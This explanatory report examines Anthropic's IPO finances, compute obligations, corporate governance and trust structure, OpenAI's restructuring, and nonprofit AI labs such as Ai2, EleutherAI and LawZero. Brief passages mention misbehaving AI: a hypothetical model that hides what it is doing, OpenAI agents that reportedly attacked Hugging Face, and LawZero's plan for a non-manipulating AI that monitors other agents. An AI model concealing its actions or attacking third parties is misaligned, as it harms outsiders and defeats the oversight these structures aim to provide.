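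| $895.4 billion | UA.News | Data-centre commitments to 2045 in the updated prospectus |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of 10 November, mostly for computing |

The first two totals may cover mostly the same firm contracts, since 80% of $518 billion is about $414 billion. The $807 billion is larger because it includes spending that Anthropic may be able to avoid. The $900.9 billion is the most useful total because it comes from the company's own accounts and includes a payment schedule. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $449 billion for the following 15 years.

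The payments to 2030 average about $106 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual sales at October's pace. Based on Tom's Hardware's figures, partners' fees and marketing take about 19% of sales, so Anthropic would need sales of about $131 billion a year to cover the average computing bill, before paying its staff. If sales kept growing as they did in October, they would reach that level in about five months.

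If sales instead stayed at $81 billion, the shortfall would be about $41 billion a year. Anthropic's $237 billion could cover that for more than five years, though staff and other costs would shorten this considerably. The contracts therefore make years of slower growth very expensive, but they do not force the company to rush out a model next month.

Some contracts also penalise weak sales directly. Anthropic can pay part of its lease costs by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to the chipmaker Broadcom. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. If a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss those conditions, it would owe this extra interest on top of losing sales.

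Customers have made no such long-term commitments, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Anthropic has some room to adjust because it uses the same computing power for research and for customers. If it paused training, it could use the spare chips to serve customers it now has to turn away, as long as people still wanted its existing models.

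#### The need for new models

That demand might not last long. By the end of a six-month pause, Anthropic would be selling only models at least six months old, and models that old now bring in less than 20% of its revenue. Its sales might fall by less than 80%, because customers who can't buy a newer Claude may keep using the old one. How many stayed would depend mostly on what rivals released during the pause. If every developer paused, old models would lose much less of their appeal.

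Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Yeni Şafak, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. But the warning does not commit Anthropic to accepting slower gains, and Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down how much the company would give up for safety.

He also found a deeper conflict between the business plan and the safety strategy. In his reading, the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet Amodei wants speed limits on the same process. Anthropic also told investors that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Amodei's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities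 research slows self-improvement slightly, but a much longer wait would threaten the plan investors have just paid for, unless rivals had to wait too.

#### Shares and scrutiny

Many Anthropic employees now have a large personal stake in the share price. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate that about 2,800 of them hold vested shares worth at least $1 million before tax. Reuters put each of the seven founders' stakes at around $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the price would cost each founder about $2 billion. Staff who no longer need their salary are freer to resign over safety, but those who stay may find it harder to argue for a decision that would make hundreds of colleagues poorer.

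Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. The promise weakens personal luxury as a motive, but a higher share price still benefits a donor who wants to fund good causes.

Public shareholders cannot force faster growth by voting, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control most of the votes that matter. Shareholders instead influence the company through its share price. A low price makes it more expensive to raise money for computing and to pay staff in shares. Anthropic must also now publish quarterly results, which will show the effects of a costly delay within months but not any disaster the delay prevented. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

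### Have rivals copied Anthropic?

If the race to the top works, rivals should adopt good practices after Anthropic does, and because of Anthropic. Dates can establish the order but not the cause, so the table lists the order of events alongside other possible causes.

| Practice | Anthropic | Rivals | What else could explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, Meta and xAI in 2025 | Pressure from governments; the Seoul commitments |
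| Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions | August 2024 | xAI in 2025 | A scandal over changes to Grok |
| Stronger safeguards against biological weapons | May 2025 | Several developers during 2025 | Their own tests could not rule out the danger |
| Embedded evaluators | September 2026 | OpenAI later in 2026, in some form | The attack on Hugging Face; a White House accord that advocated similar steps |
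| An exception for when a rival is careless | October 2024 | OpenAI in April 2025 | OpenAI's own wish for flexibility |

Safety frameworks are the best example for Amodei's argument. Anthropic published its framework first, and most later ones use a similar if-then structure, although the evaluator METR also promoted that structure in 2023. OpenAI published its version only three months after Anthropic, so it may have started work before it saw Anthropic's. Meta and xAI published theirs around the deadline they had accepted at the Seoul summit, so the summit is a more likely cause than Anthropic's example. Anthropic may still have influenced the summit by showing governments that a company could write such a framework.

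xAI would probably not have published its chatbot's instructions without the scandal over Grok. Developers that found their models might help someone make a biological weapon would probably have added safeguards anyway, though perhaps weaker ones. OpenAI had a strong reason of its own to admit evaluators after its agents attacked another company. Amodei's commitment may have influenced how much access it offered, but the incident alone could explain why it offered any.

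The table's last row shows that companies can copy a weaker rule as easily as a stronger one, so Anthropic's influence may bring it blame as well as credit.

Comparing rivals would be a better test. If recruiting drives imitation, companies that compete with Anthropic for researchers should copy it sooner than companies that don't. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks before Meta and xAI, while Mistral and Z.ai still have not. But governments and journalists watch OpenAI and Google most closely, so scrutiny could produce the same pattern. Interviews with researchers who turned down job offers, and with the managers who lost them, would distinguish the two explanations.

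### Does a careful competitor make the race worse?

Some critics think Anthropic does more harm than good even if it is sincere about safety. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they distrusted its leaders, and they created a rival that OpenAI now has to beat. Each strong Claude model gives other developers a reason to release sooner. Anthropic's success attracts investors to the whole industry, and its reputation attracts people who might otherwise have refused to build frontier AI. Its growing use of Claude for research shortens the time everyone has to learn how to control such systems.

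Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes Coxon accusing frontier developers of "gambling with our lives". In November he spoke at the protest outside Anthropic's offices, where demonstrators demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler is reporting other people's opinions and gives no number. The view has some logic, because if Anthropic has the best models and uses them most heavily to build their successors, it could reach the most dangerous systems first, however careful it is.

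Critics also doubt the company's warnings because its conduct looks so much like its rivals'. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, within about two weeks in June, both Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI was advancing too fast, released new flagship models and filed to go public.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superhuman AI for more than two decades, takes the argument furthest. Its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so any developer that built one with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. If they are right, Anthropic's better safeguards do very little to prevent extinction, and the more the company speeds up the race,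 the more harm it does.

Amodei replies that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that several would be building it even if Anthropic didn't exist. He argues that careful developers can find better safety methods, influence the others and use powerful models to defend against dangerous ones. He thinks a halt would be infeasible and would let authoritarian states get ahead. He concedes that Anthropic has made mistakes but believes it has reduced the overall risk. He says it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

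The two sides disagree about how much Anthropic's influence lowers the risk of disaster and how much the faster race raises it. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of disaster without Anthropic were 20%. If Anthropic's influence cut that by a fifth, to 16%, and the faster race then raised it by a quarter, the chance would return to 20%. Examples of good influence therefore cannot settle the argument by themselves, because the benefit also has to be larger than the harm from lost time.

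Economic theory does not settle the question either. The race models give conflicting results on whether an extra competitor raises the danger, and none of them includes a new company that teaches the others to be careful.

The answer may also be different now than in 2021. Before Anthropic existed, its founders could have stayed out and left the field with one fewer competitor. If the company closed now, its suppliers could rent the chips to other developers, and many of its researchers would probably join them. OpenAI or Google might then grow faster, with one fewer safety-minded rival. So someone could believe that founding Anthropic was a mistake and still not want it to shut down alone. This compromise is less attractive on MIRI's view, because moving staff and chips from one developer to another would leave the main danger in place.

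Evidence from inside rival companies would help most. Their planning documents from the weeks after a major Claude release could show whether managers brought forward a launch, shortened testing or added a safeguard. The critics' case would be much stronger if the release mostly made rivals hurry. Amodei's case would be stronger if rivals kept the launch dates they had already planned and added costly precautions because researchers or customers had pointed to Anthropic.

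## Can a company's legal structure protect its safety mission?

A company's legal structure can stop shareholders from forcing the directors to put profit first, but it cannot make the directors put safety first, nor can it stop employees from quitting over a board decision. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive and had to take him back within days after employees threatened to leave.

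### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies register. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider the public's interests only to the extent that doing so also benefits shareholders financially. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of these companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

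The statute does not rank these interests. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a finished model carries a small risk of disaster, and two boards study the same test results. One delays the release for six months, and the other releases the model at once. Both have probably obeyed the law, so the duty permits safety-first decisions more than it compels them.

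Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest over this balance, unless it would also do so at an ordinary company. Dario Amodei can therefore vote on a delay that might cost him a great deal of money.

Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. At a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, $2 million bought about 18,800 shares, so a wealthy safety campaigner could afford to bring a case. Winning would be much harder, because the campaigner would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or were absurdly wrong. People who don't own shares can still bring an ordinary injury claim if a model injures them.

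A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The directors choose the objectives and the measures of success, so they assess their own work, as developers do with their safety frameworks.

#### The first big court ruling

The courts had said almost nothing about these duties until July 2026, when a Delaware judge decided a dispute over MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026) reports that MPower was running out of cash when two of its lenders offered a rescue that could raise their stake from about 25% to 85%. They would pay $2.25 a share, but investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. Holders of more than half the shares demanded a vote. The directors approved the deal without one, and holders of about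 30% sued.

The judge dismissed the case before trial. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best price for shareholders. He held that this duty does not apply to a PBC, because its directors must balance other interests too. He also held that the shareholders had to allege facts suggesting that the directors had failed the statute's test, and that the shareholders had not done so.

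Shareholders who sued over a delayed AI model would probably face the same obstacle. But the protection also covers a board that releases a dangerous model over the objections of safety-minded shareholders. The ruling may not settle the question, because a higher court could disagree and these shareholders weakened their own case. They conceded that the directors had no conflict of interest and had not been grossly negligent, and they never asked for the company's internal records before suing.

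#### Giving up the status

A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware required a supermajority of shareholders to approve the change until 2020, when it dropped that rule. The clearest AI example is Elon Musk's xAI, which registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024 without announcing it. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission.

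Anthropic or OpenAI would find this harder because in Delaware the directors have to propose such a change before shareholders can vote on it, and at both companies a separate body chooses most or all of the directors. So the protection depends more on who chooses the board than on the words "public benefit".

### OpenAI's changes of form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Training models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The subsidiary capped their returns, at 100 times the original stake for the first investors, and promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors had no vote on the board's members.

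In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board reinstated Altman, and all but one of the directors from the start of the crisis soon left.

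#### Where the staff and investors got their power

OpenAI's board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not make employees work for the person it chose. The company's value lay mostly in its researchers and engineers, and Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and anyone who followed him made the employees' threat to leave credible. Without that offer, hundreds of people would have had to find new jobs one by one, and many would probably have stayed.

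*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) collects several explanations for why people without a vote can still overrule a board. Investors often provide money in stages and can withhold the next payment. A technology partner can press its own interests, and Microsoft both financed OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Employees who receive shares as pay may care more about profit than the mission. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

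The board also weakened its own position by never explaining in public what Altman had done. It was asking employees to risk their savings for a reason they did not know. They might react differently to a board that showed them test results and said a model was too dangerous to release. The crisis is therefore good evidence that staff can defeat a board, but weaker evidence that they would do so over a safety decision.

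#### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, after about a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to law-class slides by Gadinis (2026). The two officials had a say because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is one. They agreed to the change on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company.
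- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions, including a model's release.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

OpenAI's third condition is stricter than Delaware's PBC law, which lets directors weigh a danger against shareholders' returns. Anthropic's directors work under that weaker rule. Public officials as well as shareholders can object if OpenAI breaks its conditions.

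The weakness is who sits on the board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the Ben & Jerry's paper, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board. A director who has just approved a launch for the company would have to reconsider it for the foundation. The conditions keep the safety committee's chair off the company's board, but one independent person is a weak second check.

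OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried thinks this matters little as long as the attorneys general require the foundation to focus on safety. He worries more about OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. If the company's structure lowered the share price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to relax their terms.

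In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary papers for the listing that would provide that test, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). OpenAI now aims to list in the first half of 2027.

#### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and of enriching themselves at its expense. He wanted both men removed, the for-profit company dismantled and damages paid. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the damages he sought at about $130 billion, while CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts them at $150 billion.

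On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years for claims about a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known of the plans for a for-profit arm since at least 2017 and had pushed for one himself. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the verdict depended on facts about timing.

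No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the nonprofit's mission. But the case shows how poorly a donor's lawsuit protects a mission. Musk went to court five years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm. By then, investors had put in billions of dollars, and a judge would have had to take apart one of the world's most valuable companies.

#### DeepMind's attempt at independence

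After Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google already owned DeepMind and paid its bills, so the founders had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

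### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders designed the company's legal structure early, while they still controlled the company and investors had to accept its terms or not invest. They revised the structure for the listing, which left Anthropic with five classes of shares. The table draws on Financial Express and NDTV Profit reports on the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
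|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote a share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none |

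The T and F classes each consist of one share with no claim on profits. The trust appoints four of the seven directors. The founders vote on how to use the Class F share, with one vote each, so any four of them control it. Their 50.1% does not shrink if they sell their other shares or if Anthropic issues new ones.

The trust is meant to have five trustees, who choose their own successors. It does not run the company, and it can have the chief executive dismissed only by appointing directors willing to do it or replacing directors who refuse.

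#### How to dissolve the trust

Anthropic changed who can end the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter still described this "kill switch" in May 2026. According to NPR, ending the trust now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

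Outside investors can therefore no longer remove the trust without the founders, and a single founder can block its removal. The effect of the second condition depends on whose votes count. The founders have a majority on their own if they can use their Class F share. Otherwise they need support from other shareholders, because the founders and other employees together own only about a fifth of the company.

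Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. This suggests that whether the trust survives is one of the limited matters on which Class E shares carry a vote. If so, the trust's survival depends on people who work at Anthropic and have much of their wealth in its shares.

### Who could withhold a profitable model?

Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes hides what it is doing. The model would bring in billions of dollars in its first six months. Most of the board wants to withhold it until researchers understand the problem, but the chief executive, his managers and most shareholders want to release it.

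| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The board votes | A majority can withhold the model, and may consider only the mission | The trust's four directors can outvote the other three, after balancing the mission against shareholders' returns |
| The chief executive refuses to obey | The board can dismiss him | The board can dismiss him |
| Some directors change their minds | The foundation's safety committee can veto the release, and the foundation can replace the directors | The trust can replace the directors it chose |
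| Shareholders sue | They would probably lose | They would probably lose |
| Shareholders try to elect a new board | They have no power to appoint directors | The founders' votes decide three seats, and nobody but the trust can fill the other four |
| Opponents attack the structure | OpenAI can ask the attorneys general to relax their conditions | The seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust |
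| Staff threaten to leave | The board has no legal way to stop them | The board has no legal way to stop them |

Gioino reported before the listing that some board decisions at Anthropic require a supermajority. If withholding a model were one of them, the trust's four directors could not do it alone.

Either board could win every other step and still fail if too many employees left. In a repeat of the 2023 dispute, OpenAI's board would have a stronger legal position but would still depend on the company's researchers. The directors would need to persuade enough of them before announcing anything, or find some way to run the company without them. At Anthropic, a founder who agreed with the board could help by blocking an attempt to dissolve the trust and by persuading staff to stay.

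The group that can act fastest has an advantage. A listed company normally needs weeks to call a shareholder vote, and the model would stay unreleased in the meantime. Staff can act faster, as OpenAI's did when they brought Altman back in five days.

The example also assumes that the directors want to be careful. If they preferred to release the model, PBC law would not stop them. OpenAI's safety committee could still veto the release. Anthropic's trustees would have to learn of the danger, find new directors and appoint them before the launch, a slow process for a company that releases models every few weeks.

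### Are the guardians too weak or too strong?

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, expects Anthropic's trust to be too weak in a fight over an important safety decision, such as delaying a model for a few months of tests. He told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's rights.

Even if the trust keeps its powers, trustees who know that the founders can remove them may choose directors the founders like and never challenge them. Outsiders would see a board without conflict and could not tell whether the trustees agreed with management or had given up.

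Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite problem, that mission guardians can do too much. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced they would not renew the licence of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. The decision hurt Unilever's investors. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion within months, though other events may explain part of the fall. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to keep selling the ice cream forever, which was the outcome the directors had most wanted to avoid.

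Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened at OpenAI. The directors tried to remove a leader they did not trust, but he ended up more secure in his position, and most of them left. Several safety-minded researchers later left too. Fried and Reiter therefore prefer guardians whom investors can dismiss, because the threat of dismissal makes guardians restrain themselves.

Their evidence is thin, since they know of only three companies that have given such guardians the power to overrule investors with sharply different interests, and Anthropic's have not yet faced a serious conflict. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. More importantly, the guardians in the two failures lost partly because they lacked allies and practical control, which is as much an argument for giving guardians more power as for giving them less. An AI board may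 also need to act against almost everyone's wishes if a model could cause a catastrophe, since the people at risk are mostly outside the company.

Their other objection is that rivals without guardians will take whatever business the guardians refuse, and this is harder to answer. Gioino notes that few developers have followed the example, and that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not install guardians at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

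The law professors Fan and Nguyen, who compared OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, proposed that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. This would make some directors responsible for asking about danger, but it would not ensure that they understood the answers. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of testing dangerous products, but neither man made his career in AI safety.

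### The case for founder control

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic defends the Class F share in its prospectus by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. They know the technology better than any outside trustee could, and investors cannot dismiss them for delaying a model. Staff are also more likely to follow them than to follow directors they have never met, and OpenAI's board lacked that staff support in 2023.

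Control by seven people is also safer than control by one. Musk can decide alone at SpaceX, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta, but Amodei needs three other founders to direct the Class F share and all six to help end the trust. This is a real limit, although the seven are close colleagues, two are brother and sister, and all have fortunes tied to the share price.

The argument assumes that the founders are right. Protection from investors is useful when investors want the company to be reckless, but they sometimes see a danger that founders ignore. Shareholder activists at Meta raised concerns about children's safety at annual meetings for years, and Zuckerberg's voting power let the company resist them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. A founder who wrongly believes that a model is safe can dismiss investors' warnings as easily as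 their demands for faster growth.

Founders could use their control of the company to resist investors, while the trust acts as a check on the founders. For that to work, the trustees would have to be willing to appoint directors who might vote against Amodei. The trustees would also need to learn about dangers from people other than the managers who want a release. Embedded evaluators could make that easier.

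The trustees will matter more as founders leave. Once most of the seven founders have gone, the Class F share disappears and the board splits into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The trust would then be the strongest force in the company. Mowshowitz doubts it is ready, because he thinks it looks like a good corporate governance body and not an AI safety body. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who has led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His experience suits supervising directors, but the trustees may one day have to overrule a chief executive about a dangerous model, and for that he will also need colleagues who can judge the test results themselves.

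## Could nonprofits build frontier AI?

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can earn money and pay high salaries, but it must spend any surplus on its purpose. Its board could therefore hold back a profitable model without taking money from an owner. The nonprofit would not need a trust or a special class of shares to protect it from investors, but it would still need billions of dollars to build frontier AI.

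### Why a ban on sharing profits might build trust

The law professor Henry Hansmann published the leading theory of nonprofit businesses in 1980. It addresses contract failure, the problem that arises when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. A patient in an emergency, for example, has no time to compare hospitals. The managers of a nonprofit hospital, unlike the owners of a for-profit one, cannot keep the money saved by skimping on care, so they have less reason to skimp and patients have more reason to trust them.

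*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), a law article, argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms, because managers who cannot keep the money saved by poor work can still benefit by working less. A bad provider can also register as a nonprofit as easily as a good one.

Even if Hansmann is right about hospitals, his theory does not cover the worst AI risks, because the people harmed are not the buyers. A business that rents a coding agent may be happy with it, and has not been cheated, even if the same model helps a stranger design a virus. Banning the distribution of profits removes the owners' gain from skipping a precaution, but the reason to pay for precautions that customers don't want has to come from the nonprofit's mission or its funders.

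Ellman (1982) argued in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* that contract failure explains why donors prefer nonprofits but confuses the analysis of organisations that serve customers. Someone who pays for famine relief cannot easily check that the food arrived. A foundation that wants to protect strangers from an engineered disease has the same difficulty, so it has good reason to prefer a developer with no owners. However, the money for frontier AI comes from sales and investors rather than donations.

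*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) offers a different explanation for why nonprofit businesses succeed. A clear purpose guides managers and motivates staff, which partly replaces monitoring by shareholders. The paper includes for-profit companies controlled by a charity, such as the brewer Carlsberg, and counts Anthropic because of its trust. In Denmark, foundations of this kind account for roughly half of the country's research and development, so the form can support expensive science. But a foundation-owned AI company would still have to compete for customers, as Carlsberg does with other brewers.

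### Evidence from nursing homes and hospitals

Nursing homes are a good test of Hansmann's theory because residents and their families often cannot judge the care. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies covering 1965 to 2003 and pooled the results for four measures. A ratio above 1 means nonprofit homes had more of what was measured.

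| Measure | Ratio, nonprofit to for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Residents with pressure ulcers (bedsores) | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Failings found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

Nonprofits did better on all four measures, although chance could explain the differences in restraints and inspections. In 40 of the studies, all the statistically significant measures favoured nonprofits. In three, all of them favoured for-profits, and the other 39 studies fitted neither pattern.

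*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany’s Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) later found a similar gap in the official quality audits of all 10,168 German nursing homes. For-profit homes scored lower in five of six categories. They also charged about 10% less, so their lower prices may explain their lower scores.

For-profit and nonprofit nursing homes may differ in ways other than ownership, such as how ill their residents are, because owners aren't assigned at random. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* applied epidemiologists' guidelines for judging causation to the research, and noted that three systematic reviews agreed that for-profit homes gave poorer care. That makes it more likely that for-profit ownership itself worsens care, but the effect is modest and varies between homes.

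Nonprofit hospitals also seem to last longer. Hwang and Lund cite research finding that 0.9% of American for-profit hospitals closed each year, compared with about 0.2% of nonprofit ones. An organisation that expects to survive can plan further ahead, but nonprofits may last longer partly because nobody closes them when they perform badly.

The nursing home studies suggest that a nonprofit AI developer would spend somewhat more on quality that its users cannot see. They are weak evidence about catastrophes, because a careless nursing home endangers its own customers rather than the whole country. The effect is also far too small to make up for the externality. And because nursing homes don't race to be first, the studies cannot show how a nonprofit would behave if a rival were a month behind.

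### Nonprofits that build models

#### Ai2

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, makes the OLMo models. It publishes their training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished models, so researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

In March 2026 Microsoft hired Ai2's chief executive and several leading researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who led OLMo. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* connects the departures to a change in funding. Ai2's main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions, which prefers practical uses of AI to costly frontier research and wants a proposal for each project instead of paying an annual sum. According to 陳's *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟*, Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said that a nonprofit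 relying on donations could hardly compete with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

Ai2 still builds models, but its recent models are mostly smaller and more specialised. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (1 December) describes a research agent with 4 billion parameters. The largest OLMo 3 model, from late 2025, has 32 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, although newer methods get much better performance from each parameter. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is paying Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into a climate tool.

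#### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group of volunteers who wanted to copy GPT-3 and give it away. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that was for a time the largest open-source language model. It now concentrates on understanding and aligning models.

Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that a venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million if the group gave up its nonprofit status, and that its director, Stella Biderman, refused. The offer was more than 30 times the group's annual budget, which implies a budget under about $3.3 million. Foundations still ask Biderman, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" Even donors, who according to the theory should trust nonprofits most, have learned that a nonprofit can give up that status.

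EleutherAI has also depended on companies and the US government. Its early funders included the AI developer Stability AI and the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Biderman told the US Senate that the group shared a major grant of time on the government's largest supercomputer.

#### LawZero

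The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop a safer kind of AI. It started with $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) more from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026).

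Its design, Scientist AI, predicts how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how the researchers hope to achieve this:

1. The model learns to treat "someone claimed X" and "X is true" as different statements. It tries to explain human writing instead of imitating it, so it should not pick up the writers' aims.
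2. Training rewards the model for how well its theories explain the data and never for what happens after it answers. It therefore has no incentive to manipulate anyone.
3. Separate code, which people can inspect, handles searches and other actions, and a guardrail withholds answers it judges too risky.

The researchers argue mathematically that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers. Nobody has yet shown that the conditions hold in a model as capable as the best commercial ones. An honest predictor could also help a criminal who asked it the right questions, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the guardrail.

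LawZero also wants Scientist AI to monitor other developers' agents. According to TRT World, Bengio told The Guardian that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the system it monitors, so even with a safer design, LawZero would still have to cover the cost of frontier training. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method at a small scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a larger version.

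### How much money would it take?

The table assumes that a leading model costs $500 million, in line with the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report*.

| Nonprofit | Known money | How far it would go towards a $500 million model |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | $152 million over five years from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation for one project; total budget not public | 16 years of this funding |
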